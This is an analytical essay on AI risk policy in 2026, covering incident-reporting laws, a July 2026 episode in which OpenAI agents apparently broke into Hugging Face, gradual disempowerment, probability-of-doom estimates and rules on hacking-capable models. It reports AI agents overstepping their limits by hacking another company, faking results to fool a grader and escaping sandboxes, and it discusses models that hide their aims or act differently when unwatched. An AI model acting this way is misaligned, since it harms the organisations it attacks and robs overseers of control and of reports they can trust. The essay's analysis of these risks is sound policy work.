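California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are meant to ensure that people outside an AI company hear about its accidents and can learn from them. Both laws require large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define largely in terms of catastrophic risk. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 puts the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York's Act also counts serious injuries towards the 50, but excludes losses in the value of a company's shares from the damage.

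Booth reported that developers have to disclose an incident only if it risks harm on that scale. The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, is somewhat broader. It lists four kinds of incident, only one of which requires catastrophic damage to have occurred. The list is essentially the same as the one in California's SB 53, because New York's legislators rewrote their law largely to match it (City & State, 2025).

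| Critical safety incident | Harm required | The July 2026 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does | A death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk becomes reality | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Far below the threshold |
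| The developer loses control of a model | A death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out | None, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

OpenAI might have had to report only under the last row. Its agents faked results to fool a grader that did not exist, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But a regulator would have to show that trying to fool a nonexistent grader counted as getting around OpenAI's monitoring, and that this made a catastrophe materially more likely. The evidence of faked results became public only in August, so in July OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it had nothing to report.

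Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, called the gap a mistake. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, so it could not have helped either.

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version his colleagues originally passed would have forced OpenAI to disclose the attack. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change to the bill. The earlier version covered any incident that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to a summary by the law firm Willkie (2025). An AI system that breaks into another company without anyone directing it would probably meet that test, so Bores seems to be right about the original wording.

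The earlier version also allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, while the final law allows up to $1 million. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the largest fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for such a company.

New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it has occurred, while California's SB 53 allows 15 days, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). But New York exempts the reports from public records requests, and the annual summary it will publish from 2028 will not name companies. A hospital might therefore never learn that a model it used had been involved in an incident elsewhere.

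These laws mostly require a report only after someone has been hurt. A lower threshold could overwhelm a small state office if sandbox escapes are as common as OpenAI's staff member suggested, much as AI-discovered flaws have overwhelmed software maintainers. But anyone who relies on the threat arriving gradually needs a record of the small failures.

### Whether anyone acts on a warning

OpenAI responded to the July attack in August by asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed the company (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued OpenAI, arguing that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, 2026, *California is suing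 OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). The state could evidently act on an incident that its AI safety law did not cover.

It could do so only because Hugging Face had noticed the break-in and OpenAI chose to disclose its role. A company that expects to be sued after voluntarily disclosing an incident has less reason to disclose the next one, particularly if the victim hasn't noticed it.

The companies' own response is harder to judge. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly, and Millar notes that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. But METR found in November that progress was still very fast, and companies kept releasing stronger models throughout the autumn. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, also accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss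 of control, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. Some people acted on the warning, but the competition that had made the companies hurry continued.

### Losing influence without a break-in

The defences discussed so far address events such as an intrusion or an escape. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose power permanently without any such event. They say economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because none of them can run without human work. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have a reason to keep the population educated and reasonably content.

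If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, the second reason would disappear and the first would weaken. Companies that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to companies that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century. If that money went to the owners of AI systems instead, most people would have much less influence over what the economy produced.

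Governments funded mainly by taxes from AI companies might come to resemble those funded mainly by oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and answer to them less. An automated police force would also have no officers who might refuse an order.

People might not notice that they are losing influence, because they could be getting richer at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version in which growth is high and crime is low, but human decisions matter less each year. In the harsher version, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

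Kulveit and colleagues argue that healthy institutions cannot be relied on to rescue failing ones. If a government taxed AI companies and shared out the proceeds, for instance, they say people would come to depend on the state for their income just as the state stopped depending on them for tax revenue. The researchers also admit that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

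In a hospital, a takeover might begin when managers let an AI agent set the booking rules because waiting times fall. A few years later, the agent drafts the budget and recommends which clinics to close. Managers approve every change and could in principle reverse it, but by then no staff remember how to do the work, and going back to the old way would leave the hospital with longer queues than its neighbours.

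### Accumulating risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow route to catastrophe, an "accumulative" one in which many smaller harms from ordinary AI systems weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse it can't recover from. The usual account is "decisive", meaning that one extremely capable system causes one overwhelming event.

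She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and tailored propaganda have made people distrust almost everything they see. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals routinely break into household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer believe official announcements riot, and governments too busy with their own crises to cooperate slide into war. This would be an existential catastrophe without a takeover, because neither people nor machines end up in charge.

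Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites Covid-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, since trade and supply chains largely recovered within a few years. To argue for permanent damage, she would also have to claim that AI had damaged the institutions that organise a recovery.

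Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small harms would combine. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as an advantage, because it would lead regulators to monitor how harms in different sectors interact, much as financial regulators watch for risks that spread between banks. But she acknowledges that researchers don't yet know which signals would show that a critical threshold was near. Until they do, regulators could collect a lot of data and still be unable to tell a bad year from the start of a collapse.

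Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out corrective feedback, so they depict society sliding into disaster with hardly any opposition. Historically, people have organised against technologies that threatened them, and their reactions changed how those technologies developed. He isn't entirely reassured by this, because he thinks the conflict over advanced AI could itself be very disruptive, even before such AI arrives.

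The lawsuits and demands for regulation in 2026 are the kind of reaction Jedlička means. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts and protests. They argue that people will still have these tools but that the tools will stop working, because a strike has little effect on an employer that doesn't need workers. People therefore have a good chance of changing course if they object while companies and governments still need them, but Kulveit and colleagues expect rising prosperity to hide the problem during those years.

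### Why neither threat model covers the slow routes

Neither side's usual threat model clearly covers these scenarios. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and attributes it to many AI systems acting over time, rather than to any single system or event. A security team looks for a source of harm and a weakness that source could exploit. In the hospital example there is no intruder, every permission is legitimate, and the logs show only approved decisions. Least privilege doesn't help either, because managers keep deciding that the agent's work requires more access.

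Alignment researchers who focus on takeover usually look for an AI system with aims its developers didn't intend, but the hospital's agent might have no such aims. Kulveit and colleagues point out that every AI system could do exactly what its user asked while society drifted away from what people want, so aligning individual systems would not be enough.

Practitioners are aware of the danger. The national security respondents named humans ceding agency to AI as a top threat as often as they named security flaws. But practitioners lack indicators to monitor. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A hospital could start with a simpler measure, such as how many days its clinics could stay open with the agent switched off.

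## Whether a probability of doom can guide security decisions

People who warn of an AI takeover tend to give a personal probability, because nobody can measure its likelihood the way a hospital can measure how long its clinics could keep running without an AI agent. In September 2026 one of these estimates reached a very large audience, and several people who secure or build computer systems for a living objected to it.

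### The dispute of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported his claim that many executives and senior researchers chose milder words for the press but expressed fear in private. His resignation post drew over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

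Hubinger publicly backed Coxon in the post where he put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about the risk.

In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall quotes Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, as saying that the incidents so far have "generally been security incidents". Dinaburg declined to predict the future and acknowledged that alignment looks much harder than his own work. But he thought that if the immediate risk is agents accessing systems they shouldn't, better security practices might be a more attainable place to start. Someone with a very high p(doom) could agree with him,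 because his argument is about which problem people know how to work on.

Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer at the security company HackerOne, said that when 10,000 agents coordinate, a motivated and clever collective will eventually find a way. Hall points out that existing defences were developed against human attackers, who have to sleep. Aggarwal was talking about intrusion rather than extinction, but her argument is a reason to doubt that familiar methods will be enough even against intrusion.

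Rob T. Lee, a digital forensics specialist at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, gave the fullest answer from a practitioner in *Secure What Is Already Here* (Lee, 2026). He wrote it after Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra had briefed US senators on the dangers of AI, and he noted that none of the three had spent a career in cybersecurity, forensics or incident response. Lee does not put the risk of catastrophe at zero, but he thinks a security team's job is to "secure what is already here" rather than to try to predict whether humanity will exist in five years.

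Lee compares AI to a teenager learning to drive. AI safety is like teaching the rules of the road, and cybersecurity is like making sure the seatbelts and brakes work. Forbidding driving is the only way to guarantee the teenager never crashes, and Lee rejects that option. The comparison suits harms that society can survive, since engineers made cars safer by studying crashes. People who put takeover first believe society might not recover from even one failure, so they would want much better safeguards before anyone uses an AI capable of takeover.

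### The individual estimates

Other well-known people have given figures, but for different outcomes and periods. Axios collected several of these figures, and Christiano, who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September, gave his own in November.

| Person | Outcome | Period reported | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | AI doomsday | None | 99.99% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | Human extinction | None | 10% to 20% |
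| Elon Musk | AI catastrophe | None | About 20% |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover, if development continues as fast as possible | Three years | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | AI doomsday | None | No figure, but much less likely than nuclear holocaust |

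Hubinger's 10% would be about 1% a year if the risk were spread evenly over the decade. Christiano's estimate for the next year is close to ten times that, but he was estimating the chance of takeover, which people might survive. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes a lecture in which Christiano defined takeover as a situation where AI systems "call the shots" and anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover.

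Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and put the risk significantly above 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. The higher figure is consistent with his coin-flip estimate, because a constant risk of 10% a year compounds to only 27% over three years, and reaching 50% in that time takes about 21% a year.

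He also told his Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). Cancer kills about a quarter of Canadians, so most of that audience would have to face a higher chance than that of dying because of AI. A 10% risk of takeover over one year is far too low. The claim requires a high risk over many years and a takeover that kills a large share of humanity.

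These numbers look more precise than the people who give them intend. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Axios explains that inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. An aircraft engineer, however, would have test results and accident records to support such a figure.

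### How security teams put numbers on risk

Security teams often compare threats by their annual loss expectancy, which is the loss from one event multiplied by the number of times they expect the event in a year. Suppose a ransomware attack would cost a hospital $2 million and its security team expects one every twenty years. The annual loss expectancy is $2 million times 0.05, or $100,000. Better backups that halve the damage from each attack would save $50,000 a year on average, so the hospital should buy them if they cost less than that per year.

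Both inputs are uncertain, but the team can improve them. It can ask insurers how often hospitals of its size make claims, and it can practise restoring its records to see how long that takes.

The same calculation works for deaths. Take a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people, and suppose there is a 1% chance of it in the next ten years:

- 1% of 10 million is 100,000 expected deaths over the decade, or 10,000 a year.
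- At a probability of 0.01%, the result is 1,000 expected deaths over the decade, or 100 a year.

Suppose a government official expects attacks on hospitals and water systems to kill 1,000 people a year. If the probability of the AI catastrophe is 1%, it is ten times as serious as those attacks, and at 0.01% it is a tenth as serious. The official can dispute the other numbers, but the ranking depends mainly on whether the probability is above or below 0.1%, and nobody can measure it that precisely. Published group estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe differ by more than a factor of a hundred, partly because they use different definitions of catastrophe.

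Waiting a decade would hardly help the official learn whether the probability of a catastrophe in that time was 1% or 0.01%. A decade without a catastrophe would be almost equally likely in both cases, with a 99% chance in the first and a 99.99% chance in the second.

Extinction would kill so many people that almost any probability of it puts AI first. A 10% chance of 8 billion deaths within ten years equals 80 million expected deaths a year, more than the number of people who now die each year from all causes. To rank extinction below the attacks that kill 1,000 people a year, the official would have to put its probability over the decade below one in 800,000. Many practitioners may well believe the probability is even lower, but they have no more data for their estimate than Hubinger has for his.

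Officials also have to judge how much a measure would reduce the expected loss. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. His arithmetic requires a cut of 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.9%, which would be impossible if the probability were only 0.01% to start with. Mathematicians would also have no way to confirm that they had made such a cut, whereas the hospital can test whether its new backups work.

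Even in ordinary security, average losses can mislead. A fraud that costs the hospital $10,000 ten times a year has the same annual loss expectancy as a disaster that costs $10 million once a century, but only the disaster could close the hospital. Managers usually insure against such a disaster even though the premiums exceed the average annual loss. Nobody can insure humanity, so an official could reasonably give an irreversible loss more weight than the expected deaths alone would justify.

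### No base rate

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), the engineer Jake Gold argues that AI staff should stop publishing probabilities of doom. He points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Epidemiologists who forecast Covid-19 could rely on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology. Most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic assume that similar evidence supports it. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and wants people to explain how things could go wrong without adding a made-up probability.

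He is right that the number misleads people about the evidence. But officials who decide how much to spend on a threat can't avoid the question by refusing to name a probability. An official who spends nothing to prevent a takeover is acting as if one were very unlikely or couldn't be stopped. Stating a rough range at least lets colleagues see that assumption and challenge it.

Security and safety engineers already plan for events that have never happened. For example, they are preparing for quantum computers that can break encryption. In nuclear power, engineers also estimated how likely such an event was. In 1975, a US government study put the chance of a reactor core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, although no large commercial reactor had yet had such an accident. The analysts worked out which combinations of failed pumps, valves and human errors would cause a meltdown,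 and combined the failure rates of the parts. Four years later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. Later accidents suggest that the estimate was too low, but it still helped engineers see which failures mattered most.

Carlsmith's calculation has a similar structure, but his inputs are judgments, whereas the reactor analysts often had records. Researchers can measure some of the steps a takeover would require, such as how often agents act outside a test or fool a grader. They don't know how often such behaviour would lead to a lasting aim, or how often a contained incident would lead to permanent defeat.

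Counting incidents is also difficult because their classification can change. In July 2026, Anthropic described its models' break-ins as failures of operations more than failures of alignment. In September, after it found a fourth break-in, it emphasised the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness, as Hall reports. A count of alignment failures could therefore have given different totals in July and September for the same events.

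In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (Hamiel, 2026), security researcher Nathan Hamiel argues that people who fear doom seize on minuscule probabilities and exaggerate them. He cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which could not show in any of its scenarios that AI would definitely threaten humanity with extinction, but could not rule it out either. Hamiel says that nobody ever rules out destruction. His criticism is fair when people treat "we could not rule it out" as a finding of danger. However, RAND's failure to find a certain route to extinction doesn't show that the probability is minuscule. Hamiel also distinguishes extinction from disempowerment, and says that his own p(doom) is above zero if it includes disempowerment.

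### Who gains from alarm

Hamiel calls executives' warnings the "human extinction humble brag". He argues that AI powerful enough to destroy humanity would also be worth a lot of money, and that a company whose rival gives such a warning has to give one too or appear to have weaker models. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (August 2025) similarly described executives' alarm as "perversely excellent marketing", and as useful for lobbying because it implied that only they could control the technology. Some people also took Hubinger's post for deliberate fear marketing because it appeared weeks before Anthropic was due to go public.

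In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that debating the probability of doom already concedes too much to the AI industry. He says the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate by promoting the idea that a few exceptionally clever men build things nobody else can understand, and that journalists then assume the people who make the technology must know best how it affects the world.

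The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that many insiders are sincere. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he treats Coxon as a credible witness to what people at the two companies think and defends him against false stories about his career. But Marcus argues that a decade of warnings has mainly made the leading AI companies richer, because investors put billions more into them each time somebody predicts extinction. He considers the resulting concentration of power a serious danger in itself.

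A marketing motive explains a company's behaviour better than an employee's. Anthropic might tolerate talk of extinction because it makes the product sound impressive, but that doesn't explain why an employee would add that the company has no plan for controlling what it is building. Hall says "no public relations team would have signed off on" that remark. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and Yudkowsky and Soares, the best-known campaigners against superintelligence, don't sell AI models.

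A self-interested warning can also be correct. Earlier in 2026, many people dismissed the companies' claims about their new models' hacking ability as a marketing stunt. By August, *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, in the security newsletter Risky Bulletin, said the accumulating incidents seemed to have proved the companies right. This should make people slower to dismiss the next warning as hype. But it does little to support a 10% chance of extinction, because that estimate can't be tested within months as the hacking claims could.

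Practitioners also have commercial interests. Trail of Bits and HackerOne, which sell security services, both signed an open letter that OpenAI released in August, calling for collective action on cyberdefence. SANS teaches the forensics and incident response that Lee wants represented in front of senators. The security industry calls selling through fear "FUD", short for fear, uncertainty and doubt. Brenner (2026), in *AI Security Risks*, used the term in a headline, promising that cyber experts would cut through the FUD about AI killing everyone. If a financial interest were enough to discredit a warning, it would also discredit most warnings about ransomware.

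### Who enters the field

Alignment researchers might also be more worried because people who already fear an AI takeover are more likely to enter the field. Suppose 50 of 1,000 computer science graduates fear a takeover. If 20% of them and 1% of the other graduates go into alignment, the field gains 10 people who are worried and about 10 who aren't. About half of the new researchers would then fear a takeover, compared with 5% of all the graduates, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

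Once inside, people may reinforce each other's views. Cantrill (2026) says in *The contagion of fear* that Coxon probably got his fears from somebody else, and that as fear spreads, the number of frightened experts "becomes its own kind of evidence". Ten researchers who learned to worry from the same books and colleagues provide much less evidence than ten who reached the conclusion separately. Hamiel is not surprised by Hubinger's estimate, because Hubinger used to work at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI.

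Security work also selects for people who like solving problems that already exist, and then gives them years of experience with attacks that organisations survived. Lee, too, reasons from threats that people survived. As a child he heard that sitting close to the television would make him blind, and his grandparents lived with the fear of a nuclear bomb that never fell. He concludes that the dangers were real but the feared outcomes were not inevitable. This is true, but nobody would be alive to tell a similar story about a threat that had killed everyone.

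The views of people who changed their minds are more informative than those of people who entered the field already worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as having long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and be made safe. By September he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He is not an outsider, since he had written about takeover for years, but he moved a long way from his earlier position. He cites public evidence such as METR's results and hundreds of new mathematical results from AI systems.

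Gowers used to worry more about climate change than about AI. He once recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in which, by his own account, he raised only beginners' objections. He now takes the risk from AI more seriously, though he says he is far too uncertain to recommend a particular view. But accounts like his are a biased sample, because mathematicians who read about extinction and remain unimpressed rarely write essays about it.

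### Retirement savings

Lee proposes a test of whether people believe the probabilities of doom they give. He asks who is cashing out their individual retirement account, a tax-favoured American savings account. He isn't, and he assumes his readers aren't either. He concludes that "if nobody is cashing out, we believe in a better future than we admit."

Whether people have emptied their retirement accounts doesn't show whether they believe in a 10% risk of AI doom. An American man of 55 has roughly a 10% chance of dying before he is 65, but men of that age don't usually empty their accounts because of it, since they still have a 90% chance of needing the money. Someone who withdraws savings early also generally pays a 10% penalty on top of income tax, and the withdrawal does nothing to protect them from AI.

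Lee's question is harder for people who give much higher figures. Someone who saw an even chance of dying within three years would have good reason to save less and do more now, and someone who put the chance at 99.99% would have hardly any reason to save. Soares, for example, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around.

Most people's behaviour is a poor guide to their beliefs. Gowers admits that he avoided reading about extinction because he feared the moral responsibilities that might follow. He wondered whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe in a 30% risk and did little about it. He had avoided Peter Singer's book on animal welfare for a similar reason, and carried on eating meat with only slight discomfort. Security staff constantly see the same gap between belief and behaviour. An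 employee may know that criminals steal passwords and still use the same one everywhere.

Career choices are somewhat better evidence because people give up more to make them. Coxon left his job over the risk. Jacob Tsimerman announced, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, that he would give up mathematical research for AI safety, partly because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. Hubinger continues to work at a company that builds the systems he fears, but he may think he can do more good inside it, so his staying doesn't show that he doubts his own estimate. These choices can only show what people sincerely believe, and those beliefs may still be wrong.

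### A probability without a route

Several critics want an account of how extinction would happen before they discuss its probability. Marcus says that even if superintelligent machines wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how that would kill every human. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's book is the best attempt so far but finds it unconvincing. Hamiel advises people always to ask "how", and considers the usual answer, that a superintelligent system would work it out, an appeal to magic.

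Bryan Cantrill, who builds computers, gives a more specific objection. He argues that engineering takes more than intelligence because engineers have to act in the physical world, where AI can act only as far as people permit. Robots can't yet do the work that an extinction scenario requires, and he sees no sign that they will within the decade Coxon and Hubinger have in mind. Cantrill also notes that Coxon cited attacks on infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons" without elaborating, and that Coxon is an expert on neither.

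The lack of an exact script for an AI takeover doesn't make the risk zero. People asked for such a script often reply, reasonably, that an amateur can be sure of losing to a chess champion without being able to say which moves will beat them. But the amateur knows the rules and the champion's record, and nobody has either for a contest between humanity and a superintelligent machine. The comparison therefore doesn't help in deciding whether the risk is 10% or 0.01%.

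A security team needs to know the route an attack would take, because its defences work by blocking one. The hospital's security manager can't tell from a 10% chance of extinction what to patch. Christiano's argument in November was more useful because it described a specific weakness. He said that people with very little skill had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. If the companies later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal the methods and race ahead, so he wants them to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them. Constantin reports his estimate that this would take months, possibly six to twelve. A practitioner who considers his 10% absurd can still investigate whether the companies' security is that weak.

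Lee wants investigators to examine doom scenarios in the same way, starting with a network of AI agents that seizes the internet. Franzen (2026), who fears what people will do with AI more than what AI will do by itself, reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Amodei had warned AI could do this within 6 to 12 months. Lee compares such a network with Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and video recorders that made Twitter, Reddit and Netflix unreachable for most of a day in 2016. The cameras cost the attacker nothing to run, but AI agents need expensive computing power, so somebody has to pay for an account that the provider can log and shut off, or buy chips and electricity.

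No one has published what the July attack on Hugging Face cost to run, and Lee could find only the cost of responding to it. METR and Redwood Research spent roughly $400,000 on AI services in six days to reconstruct what the agents had done. OpenAI's own clean-up used three million hours of chip time, which Fortune's sources valued at between $4 million and $15 million.

Cost is a weaker barrier when the attacker uses somebody else's computers. The July agents ran at OpenAI's expense, and one group of ShinyHunters intruders used another company's stolen key to an AI service. Seizing the whole internet would presumably take far more computing power than either case did, and theft on that scale should be easier to notice. A government could run an exercise to test how quickly cloud companies would notice it and whether they could cut it off in time, even if the officials taking part put the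 chance of extinction anywhere from one in ten to one in a million.

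## What each side would do first

People can agree on much of the work even when their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of a thousand. Many of their first choices also don't compete for the same money, because a hospital, an AI company and a government each control different things. The two sides clash when a measure one side wants would weaken the other's defences, most of all over who may use AI models that are good at hacking.

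### Two lists of priorities

A security team usually starts with work it can finish soon. It installs patches, limits people and AI agents to the access they need, keeps logs and rehearses its response to a break-in. Lee would also involve forensic investigators and incident responders in testing new AI models.

Researchers who prioritize takeover risk would start with alignment research. They think this research is behind, so they also tend to want slower development and limits on the most capable models.

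| Measure | Security practitioners | Researchers who put takeover first | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, strong passwords, backups | First | Useful, since an escaped AI system could exploit the same weaknesses | Partly |
| Minimal access for agents | First | High, above all inside AI companies | Yes |
| Logs and incident response | First | High, as long as people can understand the logs | Yes |
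| Independent testing of models | High | High | Yes |
| Monitoring of agents | High | High, including what agents write in their reasoning | Yes |
| Duty to disclose incidents | High | High | Yes |
| Alignment research | Rarely part of the job | First | No |
| Limits on the most capable models | Divided | Widely supported | Disputed |
| Slower development | Divided | Widely supported, now or as an option for later | Disputed |

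The national security survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues gives some idea of how much practitioners trust these measures. In its summary, 79% of respondents rated testing and evaluation as effective against catastrophic AI risk and 74% said the same of technical safeguards, but only 44% did so for international coordination. A more detailed passage gives 74% and 69% for the first two, perhaps because the summary's percentages exclude people who were unsure.

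A worldwide slowdown would depend on international coordination, the measure these practitioners trusted least. Even so, 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10% were against. They also strongly supported some limits on AI. For example, 96% agreed that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, a rule that would protect people from a faulty warning system as well as from a hostile one.

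Even where both sides support a measure, they may want different work done. A practitioner testing the hospital's agent might try to trick it into releasing patient records, while an alignment researcher might check whether it behaves differently when nobody appears to be watching. Both need access that the developer controls and staff who don't answer to the developer, so one public laboratory could serve both. According to the survey's foreword, the US government still lacks this kind of independent capacity. Both sides also want companies to disclose incidents, but the new state laws set reporting thresholds too high to cover most of the cases from summer 2026.

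### Who may use models that can hack

Defenders looking for flaws to repair ask AI models nearly the same questions as attackers looking for flaws to exploit. Companies have responded by limiting who can use their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, or by making models refuse many requests about hacking. The US government also intervened in the summer of 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict parts of it. Nolan found few rules behind these decisions and little transparency.

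In August, Schneier argued that restrictions of this kind are futile and leave defenders with weaker tools. The software around a model, called a harness, controls what the model sees and what it can do. He says a cheap model in a sophisticated harness can match a leading one, so blocking access to the leading models doesn't prevent people from gaining the ability to hack. Anyone can also run Kimi K3 on their own computers, where no company can block a request. Schneier thinks any remaining American lead is only a few months and points out that most restrictions apply in only one country, so they would mainly affect people who obey them.

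His main example is Hugging Face. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company, its staff could not use the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic to analyse the attack and plan a defence, because both developers limit what their models will do in cybersecurity. The staff used GLM-5.2 instead, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Some American companies have special access to the restricted abilities, and Schneier guesses that Hugging Face was left out because of its French origins.

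He expects the problem to get worse. AI models write more and more software, and if models keep improving, newer ones will attack the software that older ones wrote. Defenders will then need the newest models to find the flaws first. He wants the US government to make clear that it will not ban models with advanced hacking skills.

Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that the companies designed their limits badly. They could fix that problem without opening the models to everyone, for instance by verifying a victim's identity and unlocking a model within an hour. But such an arrangement would probably miss many of the organisations that need help most. One respondent told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that the targets at highest risk were "under-resourced operators of essential services" such as water and rural power. A small utility may have nobody to apply for access, or to use the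 model if it got access.

Neither looser nor tighter rules for customers would have prevented the attack, because the agents were already running inside OpenAI. For people worried about takeover, rules on how a company tests and uses its strongest models internally therefore matter at least as much as rules on who can buy them.

A lead of a few months can still be valuable to people who can use it. Mozilla used its early access to Mythos Preview to repair Firefox, but many volunteer maintainers couldn't keep up. Attackers also seem to benefit from the leading commercial models, since hundreds of the people Anthropic banned for malicious hacking had chosen Claude when free models were available. But that is weak evidence that bans work, because Anthropic can't see how many of those people moved to a model that nobody monitors.

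The companies disagree about open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others backed a letter that presented these models as the path to safety, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anthropic did not sign. In a response quoted by Willison, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about authoritarian governments and about models being "misused to carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks". He also wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. But he said Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weights models. Each position suits the company that holds it, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

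Schneier's argument about hacking doesn't transfer easily to biology. A maintainer can sometimes patch a program within hours, and the model that found the flaw may be able to write the patch. Protecting people against a new pathogen takes much longer. Only 25 respondents answered the survey's questions on chemical and biological weapons, but most of them were specialists. Thirteen thought AI favoured attackers and three thought it favoured defenders. Others stressed that growing and spreading a pathogen is still the hard part. A government could reasonably accept Schneier's case for giving defenders strong hacking models and still restrict what those models reveal about pathogens.

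Another reason alignment researchers worry about open release is that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. If a developer discovered that a model it had published was hiding its aims, it could shut down the copies on its own computers but not the ones other people had installed.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

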